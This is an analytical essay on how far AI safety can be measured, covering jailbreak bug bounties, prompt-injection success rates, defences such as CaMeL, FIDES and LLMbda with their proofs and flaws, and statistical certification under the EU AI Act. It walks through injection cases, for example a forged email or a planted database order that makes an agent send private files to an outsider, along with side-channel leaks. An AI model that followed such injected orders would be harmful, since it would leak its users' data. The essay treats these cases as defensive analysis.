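A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses, and they may use methods that the developer has not considered. Anthropic used to publish the results of live bounties for prompt injection, but it was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it released that model's system card. Bounties also test safeguards against jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user. In those bounties, testers often look for a general bypass, a single method that defeats the safeguards on nearly every request.

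Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours on a system and nobody finds a general bypass. If each hour had the same independent chance of success, the upper bound on the rate would be three discoveries per 1,000 hours. At that rate, outsiders who spent 10,000 hours on the system after its release would make 30 discoveries. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, there is a 9% chance that no one would find a general bypass in those 10,000 hours.

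Even this calculation is generous, because it treats every hour of attack as equally productive. Attackers learn from their failures, so later hours may be far more productive than early ones. Participants also differ in skill, and a capable one may keep a working attack secret if it is worth more than the reward. Once an attack is found, the success rate per hour of searching no longer matters, because anyone who learns the method can use it immediately.

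A bug bounty can leave a jailbreak undiscovered, as events after the release of Fable 5 show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 9 June, lists an external bug bounty among the tests of its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic judged that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that by 1 July the company had added a classifier to stop a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases.

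Whether a test finds a bypass also depends on who decides what counts as one. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and that the others contained only general information from public sources. That may well be correct, but Anthropic was judging a challenge to its own safety claim. A bounty gives clearer evidence if its organisers define success beforehand and let somebody else apply the definition.

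A bounty that nobody wins can show that people with certain skills and tools worked for a certain number of hours, for a stated reward, and did not succeed. A customer can compare that effort and reward with what an attacker would gain. Estimating a failure rate in use from this result would require knowing who will attack, how hard they will try and what they will learn from each other.

### What the rates are still good for

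Developers can reply that they rarely need an absolute failure rate. They can tell whether a new model or safeguard is an improvement by running the same attacks against the old and new versions. Some of the measured improvements are too large to dismiss just because it is uncertain what real attackers will do. On Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. Anthropic had earlier reported that replacing the old safeguards in its Chrome extension with better ones cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 7.6% to 1.4%.

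The rates can also help customers choose between systems. On the later edition of Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. Anthropic reports only models that were not targets in the competitions, because attackers had tailored their attacks to the models that were.

But models can rank differently on different tests. OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 in three variants, Sol, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in content, in which attacks succeeded least often against Luna (2.94% on average) and most often against Sol (3.77%). On Gray Swan's first edition, with 15 attempts, the rate was lowest for Sol (20.0%) and highest for Luna (43.9%). Whether Opus 5 or Fable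 5.1 ranks as the safer coding agent also depends on which of Shade's two versions is used. A ranking is more trustworthy when several unrelated tests produce it and when the gaps are as wide as the one between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Comparing companies is even harder if each chooses its own tests. VentureBeat points out that the tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only one setting (connections to outside services) and used known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a related limit in tests of the model's own conduct: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

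The developers' best argument may be that a low success rate forces attackers to make more attempts, which makes them more likely to be caught before they succeed. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1% risk of the attacker being noticed and shut out. If each attempt succeeds 17.8% of the time, the attacker has a 96% chance of succeeding before being caught. At a success rate of 0.2%, that chance falls to 17%. This benefit disappears if the attacker can practise unnoticed on a private copy of the agent, which anyone can do with a product on public sale.

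Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from. On that view, developers should keep working to reduce the measured rate, and a zero mainly means that they need harder tests. Willison wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if an attacker took control.

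## AI agents made secure by design: a guarantee that does not depend on the model

Developers can follow Willison's advice by assuming that an attacker will eventually fool the model. They then design the surrounding program so that even a fooled model cannot cause a particular harm, which lets them make a deterministic claim about that harm.

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to read a supplier's latest email and send the price list to the address in it. The assistant can open any of her files and send it to anyone. An attacker who forges the email could add an instruction to send the payroll file too, which would change what the assistant does. The attacker could also give their own address for the price list, which would change only the data the assistant uses. Either attack might work on an ordinary assistant.

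### How CaMeL contains a fooled model

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, has a separate mechanism for each trick. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, it extends a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads. The planning model sees Ana's request and a description of the tools, but never the email. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, for example:

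```
email = read_latest_email(sender="supplier")
address = ask_reading_model("Which address wants the price list?", email)
send_file("prices.pdf", to=address)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the plan. On the second line, it passes the email to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return a value. If the email contains an order to send the payroll file, the reading model cannot carry out the order or add a line to the plan, and can at worst return the wrong address.

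To deal with a wrong address, the interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The address inherits the email's label because the reading model derived it from the email. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. Ana's company might allow files to go only to addresses that Ana typed herself. The interpreter would then refuse to send the price list to an address from an email.

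The same policy also blocks the supplier's genuine address, because it has the same label as a forged one. To get the price list sent, Ana has to approve the address or include it in her request.

CaMeL checks tool calls against its policies one at a time, while the plan is running. Nikolaou and colleagues also check the whole plan before it starts. Their tool turns the plan into a diagram of possible steps and tries to prove that every path through it obeys a rule, such as "never disconnect a computer from the network without approval". If a path breaks the rule, the tool sends that path to the planning model, which can repair the plan before any tool has run. The checking tool simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

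### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, banking, chat and travel software. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites CaMeL's original results, in which CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as much input text. There were no successful attacks of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop.

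The benchmark recorded two attacks as successful, and *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains both. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as an attack.

Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL on the banking tasks and sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that would never appear in the plan for the user's task, like sending Ana's payroll file. Separating planning from reading should stop these attacks without any policy. In the other 47, as with the false address, the attacker can misuse an action already in the plan.

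With CaMeL's policies switched on, none of the 588 completed attack runs succeeded. But the runs repeat the same 144 combinations, and only 47 of those seriously test the policies, so the result is weaker evidence than 588 independent trials would be. If each of the 47 counts as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 6%. Any claim of a much lower rate has to rely on the argument about CaMeL's design.

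With policies switched off, a few attacks succeeded, including some in the group of 97. One task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each available tool, so an attacker who wrote the file could choose which tool to run without changing the program.

### Information-flow control in FIDES

CaMeL's planning model has to commit to a plan before it knows what the email contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. Information-flow control means attaching labels to data, carrying them through every computation, and checking them before an action.

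FIDES uses an integrity label to mark data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label to list who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. If Ana and Ben may read the payroll file, and Ana, Ben and the supplier may read the price list, a document that quotes both may go only to Ana and Ben.

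The model's conversation has a label too. Once the model reads the email, the whole conversation is labeled untrusted, and a strict policy would stop the model from sending any file. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If the model needs a fact from the email, a second model without tools extracts it in a fixed format.

The answer's format limits how much an attacker can influence Ana's assistant. A forged email can contribute at most one bit if the answer must be "yes" or "no", and at most three bits if it must be one of eight categories. A designer might accept such an answer as trusted. But an email address is free text, so accepting one from the email would let the attacker name any recipient.

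With appropriate policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With policy checks off, practical attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tried, including FIDES. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. This suggests that agents complete more tasks when data is hidden than when it taints the conversation. The basic agent was also working under the policies, so the comparison doesn't show whether enforcing them reduces task completion.

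### What the machine-checked theorems prove

Labels protect data only if the software tracks them correctly, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes does not. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if Ana's bank balance is not above some limit. If the balance is above the limit, the program skips the change. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when it runs an assignment, so "rich" keeps its public label even though its value now depends on the secret balance. An attacker can then learn that the balance is high by having the program send an email only if "rich" is true.

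A second leak can occur when CaMeL retries a failed plan. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, and the retry loop lies outside the part of the program that tracks labels. Each attempt reveals at most one bit, but an attacker who can cause enough retries could recover the whole secret. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises the broader concern that features of Python, such as its error handling, prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

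To rule out such mistakes, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label that every operation updates. They proved their theorems in Lean, which checks each step of a proof by computer. Their main theorem concerns noninterference, the property that data of one kind cannot influence results of another. If two inputs differ only in their untrusted parts, for example because one contains a genuine email and the other a forged one, every trusted result has the same probability for both, apart from differences caused by runs that do not finish.

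The allowance for unfinished runs has an exact limit. Let d₁ and d₂ be the probabilities that the two runs do not finish, where a run that a policy stops counts as unfinished. Then

half the sum of the differences in probability over all results ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2.

If both runs always finish, the difference is zero. An attacker can still stop Ana's assistant from doing its job, but cannot change a trusted result. The theorem holds for every program in the language, including programs a model writes while the agent is running, regardless of how well the model resists attacks.

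The guarantee assumes that developers label each source of data correctly and check labels before every sensitive action. It covers trusted results only if the program contains no endorsement, which is an explicit command to treat untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot leak secrets, but a planner can still endorse a false address by mistake.

An agent they built in this language, Randori, resisted all but two of 1,296 attack runs on the banking tasks. Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the agent had to make the payment specified in a file, and the plan had endorsed the file's contents. With endorsement switched off, both the attack and the task failed. Ana's request has the same problem, since she told the assistant to use whatever address is in the email.

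#### The fence theorem and its assumptions

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) starts from the objection that noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests is supposed to reveal the user's free hours to strangers. Dongol therefore compares the assistant with a reference assistant that has the same plan and restrictions, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real assistant counts as secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference assistant.

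Dongol proved several theorems in Isabelle/HOL, another proof-checking system, in about 31,600 lines. The simplest to apply is the fence theorem. In plain words:

> Suppose that the first time the assistant reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injected order could make it call. Then an attacker can learn only those differences between the user's secrets that the same attacker could also learn from the reference assistant.

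The theorem covers every plan, and an attacker may choose which texts the model treats as orders. But it has assumptions:

- Each injected order results in a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so its timing cannot depend on a secret or on which calls the monitor refused.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the messages that get out, but not their timing or any refusals. The theorem compares only runs in which the same number of messages reach the attacker between reads.
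- The run comes to an end. A further theorem covers endless runs if the model cannot go on obeying injected orders forever.
- A trusted planner writes the plan, and every tool call and every read passes through software that enforces the restrictions.

For Ana, the fence means that her assistant can send the price list to an address she typed and then read the email, but cannot send the list after reading the email. If the assistant lost the sending tool only after reading the email and the payroll file, an injected instruction could send the payroll file before the tool was removed. A monitor that refuses every call would be perfectly secure by this definition. Dongol points out that the definition ignores lost usefulness, since the reference assistant loses the same tools.

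The definition also misses some leaks. Suppose the plan lets the attacker guess Ana's password and shows whether the guess was right. An injected order that reveals the whole password does not count as a new leak, because for any two passwords, some guess would already have distinguished them. Dongol gives a stricter definition that counts this leak. The proof of the fence theorem also avoids the problem, by matching each run with a reference run in which the attacker sent the same text and saw the same messages.

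### When one agent gives orders to another

Many products divide the work among several agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole group. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague named Julie a summary of some job applications. A second agent read the applications from a database where the researchers had hidden an order to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator put the resulting summary into its instructions to a third agent, which handled messages. CaMeL treats an agent's instructions as trusted, so the third agent wrote a plan that sent the summary to both Julie and the outsider.

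Multi-CaMeL, the extension by Peters-Gill and colleagues, gives agents one channel for instructions, which may not depend on anything a tool returned, and another for data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees. They give a theoretical argument that untrusted data then cannot add any action to the agents' combined plan, although it can still influence which of the planned branches runs.

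They tested the system on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

By the rule of three, zero successes in 949 independent attacks give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the attack success rate. The bound is the same for GPT-5.5 without the defence, so this test gives no reason to prefer the protected version. The reason to prefer it is the design argument, which also covers untried attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the tests with no policies, so neither the argument nor the test result covers the misuse of actions already in the plan, such as sending the price list to a false address.

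They measured usefulness mainly on a different benchmark, AssetOpsBench, whose tasks concern industrial equipment. Putting CaMeL in each agent separately reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points compared with unprotected agents. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points, for a total loss of about 25 points.

### Which results are proofs

A proof and a test result in the same paper may apply to different systems. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that checks each tool call just before it runs, using the user's request and a record of where the call's data came from. Li, Wang and colleagues prove that a strict configuration cuts every dangerous path of influence that its records represent. But all their experiments use a looser configuration, which can allow some calls that the strict one blocks. The looser configuration reduced task completion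 by at most three percentage points, but a buyer of the strict version couldn't rely on that figure.

| Result | Kind of evidence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted data cannot change trusted results in LLMbda | Machine-checked proof | Correct labels and checks, no endorsement |
| Injected orders add no leak behind Dongol's fence | Machine-checked proof | The assumptions listed above |
| Untrusted data cannot add actions under Multi-CaMeL | Argument on paper | The interpreter keeps the two channels apart |
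| Strict PACE cuts the paths of influence it records | Proof | The records include every relevant path |
| FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack | Measurement | The benchmark's attacks and suitable policies |
| 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded against Randori | Measurement | Banking tasks and known attacks |
| No success in 949 attacks per model on Multi-CaMeL | Measurement | Known attacks, no policies |
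| 3.2 points fewer tasks completed with Multi-CaMeL | Measurement | Compared with separate CaMeL agents |

### What can still go wrong

Ana's assistant can follow every rule and still mislead her. If the forged email says that the supplier has changed its bank account, an accurate summary repeats the false claim, and Ana may pay the wrong person. The rules allow the summary, and no label can show whether its content is true. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude such harms from its guarantee.

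The policies may also be wrong. A rule that files may go to anyone in Ana's contacts doesn't protect her files if the assistant adds every new correspondent to her contacts. The labels can be wrong too. These systems trust the user's request, so if Ana pastes a paragraph from the email into it, they trust the attacker's words as part of her instruction. Narisetty and colleagues warn that in the deployed form of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

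Some defences ask a language model to write the policies. *CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) tested this with 15 freely available models, most of them small. In three such defences, the models' policies let attacks through for 14, 13 and 11 of the 15 models. The attacks succeeded because the policies permitted them, even though the software enforced those policies reliably.

When a policy blocks a useful action, the usual remedy is to ask the user. The guarantee then depends on the user's attention, and most of Anthropic's paid testers let a dangerous command through. A permission can also be too broad. Dongol describes an assistant that asks for permission to send one message, without tying the permission to particular content. An injected order can use that permission to send private data before the approved message goes out. If Ana approves an exact file and recipient, the injected order can send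 only that file to that recipient.

Even exact approval can leak information through a side channel, a route by which information escapes without appearing in any message. In one of Dongol's examples, an injected instruction tries to send Ana's private data before her approved reply. The monitor allows this only if the data and the reply are identical, in which case the reply arrives one step early. An attacker who can time the reply learns whether they match. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side channels in their own system, one of which used errors that an attacker could trigger.

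Faulty software can break the guarantee too. Besides the leaks described earlier, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treats untrusted text as trusted once a program inserts it into a longer piece of text. Multi-CaMeL inherits CaMeL's flaw with skipped assignments, so its software may not always keep the two channels apart as the argument requires. LLMbda's proofs cover the interpreter but not the code that contacts the model over the network. An assessor can express the remaining doubt as a probability of perfection, as with reactor software.

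### Tests by attackers who know the defence

Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve published defences that rely on the model or on a filter to recognise an attack. Adaptive attackers defeated most of these defences more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues argue that researchers have tested defences like CaMeL and FIDES almost entirely against fixed lists of attacks, the same kind of test that had given the twelve their good reputations.

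They then ran an adaptive test of one defence, Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules. Their agent used a small 7-billion-parameter model. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, so adapting the attack did not help.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company developing security tools of this kind, suspect that their changes made the attack less persuasive to the agent. They used one handwritten attack template and did not run an automated search for better wording. Li and colleagues ran a small adaptive search against PACE, and none of its 30 attempts to exceed the user's authority succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on that attacker's success rate would be about 9.5%.

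More persuasive wording should not help an attacker against CaMeL if its assumptions hold, because the design already allows for the model that reads untrusted data to obey any instruction it finds there. A capable attacker would instead look for a mislabelled source, a loose policy or a flaw in the interpreter. Progent's weak point is that a language model writes its rules and can update them during a task. A good adaptive test should focus mostly on these parts, because trying thousands of new phrasings would mainly test the model's resistance to injected instructions, which the guarantee doesn't rely on.

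### Whether the guarantee is worth the lost tasks

The loss of usefulness varies widely. Garby and colleagues ran each of the 16 banking tasks three times without attacks and counted how many the agents completed.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 67% | 71% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 38% | 38% |
| Randori, labels enforced | 75% | 65% |
| Randori, labels enforced, no endorsement | Not reported | 54% |

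CaMeL's policies cut its task completion almost in half. Randori seems to avoid this loss, but it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and may endorse untrusted data. Without endorsement, its result with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 65% to 54%, so part of its advantage comes from permitting more. The results are also imprecise because they come from only 16 different tasks.

Some of the drop in completed tasks is unavoidable because the tasks require what the policies forbid. Garby and colleagues report that another system with similar policies completed 8 of AgentDojo's 21 chat tasks, down from 15, and that CaMeL completed 7. Ana's original request also requires something the policies forbid, but she could often avoid the problem by typing the supplier's address. The wording of benchmark tasks is fixed, so the measured drop may overstate how much users lose once they learn how the system works.

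The rest of the loss comes from planning too early. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failed tasks in their tests needed a step that became apparent only after the agent had seen some data. Stronger models plan better and lose less. CaMeL lowered the scores of their two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, by an average of 13.4 percentage points on the industrial tasks, compared with 21.6 points across all five models. Weak models can fail too often for CaMeL to be practical. In Nakayama's tests, CaMeL's plans failed to run in up to 68% of attempts.

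Before the agent reads any data, Nakayama's own design, CapLite, fixes the actions that can change anything. It allows such an action only if the user's request states whom and what it affects. This avoids asking the model for a plan that is also a security rule. In tests on AgentDojo, none of 13,935 attacks succeeded. But CapLite completed only 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 27.2% for CaMeL, and it would refuse to send Ana's price list to an address that appears only in the email.

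A customer can compare the cost with the exposure it removes. Let u be the drop in the share of tasks completed, v the value of a completed task, e the expected number of successful attacks per task without the guarantee, and L the loss from one attack. If the guarantee prevents all of these attacks, it pays for itself when

e × L > u × v.

The email agent considered earlier obeys 1% of hidden orders and fails once in a million emails, so e is 10⁻⁶ if each task involves one email. With CaMeL's original loss of seven percentage points, a successful attack would have to cost more than 70,000 times the value of a completed task for CaMeL to be worth using. If each task saves Ana a dollar's worth of work, the threshold is $70,000. A leaked payroll file might well cost that much, but a leaked price list probably would not. If an adaptive attacker raises the success rate from 1% to 50%, the threshold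 falls to $1,400.

The best argument against the secure design is that strong models now resist most known attacks without it, while it is certain to lose some tasks every day. Users who find the assistant too restrictive may also switch to an unprotected one. In the design's favor, a customer can measure the lost tasks in a week, but nobody knows how to measure how often future attackers will succeed. The guarantee also still holds if the model is replaced, provided that the new one writes sensible plans, whereas an attack success rate has to be measured again.

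The customer can make different choices for different actions. Ana's assistant could summarise emails under loose rules and enforce strict ones only when it sends a file, since she cannot take a file back. The assistant would stay mostly as useful for reading, though Ana would have to type an address now and then. Even the loose rules would have to keep untrusted text away from the planning model, because otherwise an attacker could help write the plan that the strict rules are applied to.

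## Proposals to certify AI systems against a fixed failure probability

A company choosing an email assistant can decide for itself how much risk to accept, but when an AI system diagnoses disease or sorts job applicants, a regulator has to decide on behalf of people who did not choose the system. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the first comprehensive law on AI, gives regulators that task but does not set a maximum failure rate.

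### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's main testing duties apply to high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in education, law enforcement and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and their instructions for use must state their accuracy and how the developer measured it. According to the Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, developers must test a system before selling it, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The remaining risk must also be "judged to be acceptable".

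The Act therefore requires a threshold without giving a number. It leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, and companies that follow these are presumed compliant. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the standards in 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they have published only one, on quality management. The accuracy standard is still a draft. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes it as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a single failure rate for uses as different as skin cancer apps and exam marking.

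In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the high-risk rules and cited the late standards as one reason. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, expect the standards to prescribe procedures and leave the thresholds to developers, most of whom may assess their own systems. They also show why a threshold means little until somebody defines what counts as a failure. The maker of one skin cancer app claims 99.8% accuracy. If two people in 1,000 have melanoma, an app that tells everyone they are healthy is also right 99.8% of the time, even though it misses every cancer. Galisai (2026) proposes that general standards set out the process and the form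 of the evidence, while separate documents for each sector set the thresholds. That seems the most likely way for numerical thresholds to be introduced, since the tolerable error rate may differ between uses.

### A public limit, then a test

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying systems in two stages. First, an authority publishes an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions, ε, in which the system must meet it. Then a statistical test gives an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes if that bound is no higher than δ.

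Proponents compare the failure threshold δ to a speed limit, which reflects a judgment about how many accidents society will tolerate in exchange for mobility. Engineers cannot derive such a number from the product. Publishing δ in advance lets the people affected argue about it and stops a developer from choosing a threshold after seeing the results.

Levy and Perl take aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour as proof that regulators can certify complex systems against a fixed failure probability. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, because that figure excludes software faults. Their proposal would therefore hold neural networks to a stricter standard than aviation applies to ordinary software.

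### How RoMA estimates a small probability

The test in the second stage uses a tool called RoMA, which only needs to run the network and never looks inside it. Suppose a network correctly recognises a pedestrian in a photograph. RoMA estimates how often a random disturbance would make it fail:

1. It makes many copies of the photograph, say 1,000, and changes each one at random within the limit ε.
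2. It runs the network on every copy and records the highest score that any wrong answer receives.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal curve, using a standard check called the Anderson-Darling test. If they don't, it rescales them with a mathematical function (the Box-Cox transformation) and checks again.
4. It fits a normal curve to the scores and calculates the area under the curve beyond the score at which a wrong answer would win. This area, the tail probability, is the estimated chance of failure.

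Suppose the recorded scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a wrong answer wins at 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the tail probability is about 10⁻⁹. RoMA can calculate this figure from a sample with no failures, since the highest of the 1,000 scores would typically be only about 0.36.

By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without a failure support an upper bound of 0.3%. RoMA's estimate is three million times lower, and the difference comes entirely from assuming that the curve keeps its shape where there are no data.

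#### What the curve can miss

Small errors in the fit greatly change the estimate this far into the tail. If the true standard deviation were 5% larger, the tail probability would be more than five times higher. Taking more samples would reduce this error, but it is harder to detect that the scores don't follow a normal curve at all. Suppose one disturbance in 10,000 erases the pedestrian's outline, and the network then always fails. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 copies has this disturbance. Their scores could then fit a normal curve perfectly, and RoMA would give an estimate of 10⁻⁹ when the true rate is 10⁻⁴. The Anderson-Darling test wouldn't detect the problem, because it checks only the scores that RoMA has collected.

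Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so lead to an unsafe system being certified. This is hard to reconcile with their calling the result a "definitive" upper bound.

The main evidence offered for RoMA is a comparison with exact counting on the ACAS Xu networks. Exact counting repeatedly divides the inputs into smaller regions until it can calculate what share of inputs cause a failure. RoMA's probabilities came within 1% of the true ones in under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours and timed out after a day on slightly larger networks.

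This is good evidence that RoMA works at moderate failure rates. In another comparison, on language models reading text with random typing errors, RoMA estimated that the models withstood 94.44% and 93.94% of the changes in two cases, and the true shares were 94.61% and 93.84%. Failures at a rate of 5% or 6% occur dozens of times in 1,000 samples, so the curve needs little extrapolation. An error of 0.1 percentage points is excellent at that rate, but it is a million times larger than a limit of 10⁻⁹. In the second case the estimate was also too optimistic, which an upper bound should not be.

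With typing errors, the scores also often failed the normality test, even after rescaling, and RoMA then offers no formal guarantee. Levy and Perl suggest either checking every possible input, which is rarely feasible, or narrowing the conditions until the scores look normal. For text, that could mean replacing words with similar ones instead of introducing typing errors. But users will still make typing errors, and the authority fixed the conditions in the first stage so that nobody could adjust them to suit the test. A simpler remedy is to count the wrong answers instead of fitting a curve to the scores. The rule of three works whatever shape the scores have, though it needs far more samples to support a low failure probability.

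### From one photograph to many

RoMA's result applies to one photograph. A second tool, gRoMA, draws a random set of photographs from one category, such as pedestrians, runs RoMA on each, and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far this average is likely to be from the average for the whole category. For n independent values between 0 and 1, and a margin of error t,

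P(sample average misses the true average by t or more) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives n = ln(40) / (2t²). For a margin of 10⁻⁴, that is 3.69 / (2 × 10⁻⁸), or about 1.8 × 10⁸ photographs. A developer who needs only an upper bound can use the one-sided version, which replaces ln(40) with ln(20).

| Margin, or failure rate to rule out | Hoeffding, two-sided 95% | Hoeffding, one-sided 95% | Trials without a failure, 95% |
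|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18,445 | 14,979 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.8 million | 1.5 million | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 184 million | 150 million | about 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | about 3 billion |

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many samples because it has to hold even for values that vary as much as coin tosses, while the results of a very reliable system hardly vary at all. Reducing the margin tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many samples, rather than ten times as many. Even with 150 million pass-or-fail trials and a limit of 10⁻⁴, a system could fail only about ten times and still pass under Hoeffding's inequality, compared with about 14,800 times under the exact Clopper-Pearson method.

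Levy and Perl call the inequality "notoriously conservative", yet they present it as a way to plan the number of samples for a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence. They don't give that number, which is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs for the one-sided version. Processing a million photographs per second would take 73,000 years, and RoMA also has to make many perturbed copies of each.

Failure-free testing has its own drawback, since a system that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of getting through the 30,000 trials. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a test that tolerates some failures. If p₀ is the limit, p is the true rate, both are small, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of each kind of wrong verdict, then

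n ≈ (1.645 × (√p + √p₀))² / (p₀ − p)².

If the limit is 10⁻⁴ and the true failure rate is half that, certification takes about 315,000 trials. This is ten times the number needed when no failures occur, but less than 1% of the number required by Hoeffding's inequality.

gRoMA's certificate would have two gaps even with unlimited photographs. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for chance variation in which photographs are drawn, but not for errors in the fitted curves. If RoMA underestimates the failure rate for most photographs, the average will be too low as well. gRoMA also uses only photographs that the network already classifies correctly, so a network that misses 2% of pedestrians in undisturbed photographs could still earn an excellent score. A developer would have to measure those mistakes separately and add them to the total.

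### The braking system

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a car's automatic emergency brake, which uses a neural network to spot pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and divide it among the conditions that could cause a failure:

sum over all conditions of (share of use × chance of failure in that condition) ≤ δ.

The conditions are glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. Suppose noise is always present, glare affects 5% of driving and scratches affect 0.1%. The authority could then allow failure probabilities of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for noise, 8 × 10⁻⁹ for glare and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for scratches, which add up to 10⁻⁹ when weighted by how often each condition occurs. The limit therefore allows a higher failure probability in rarer conditions. This is a sensible way to turn one number into separate targets for engineers, provided the list of conditions is complete.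 Glare on a scratched lens, for example, may be far worse than either problem alone and would need its own entry.

Levy and Perl don't certify a system in the case study. They report no measured failure rate and leave tests on a real system to future work. They also don't explain how to convert failures per picture to failures per hour. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if every missed picture counted as a failure, the limit per picture would be about 10⁻¹⁴. One missed picture seldom matters, because the next arrives a thirtieth of a second later. But two seconds of glare could spoil 60 pictures in a row, and treating those misses as independent would make the brake look much safer than it is.

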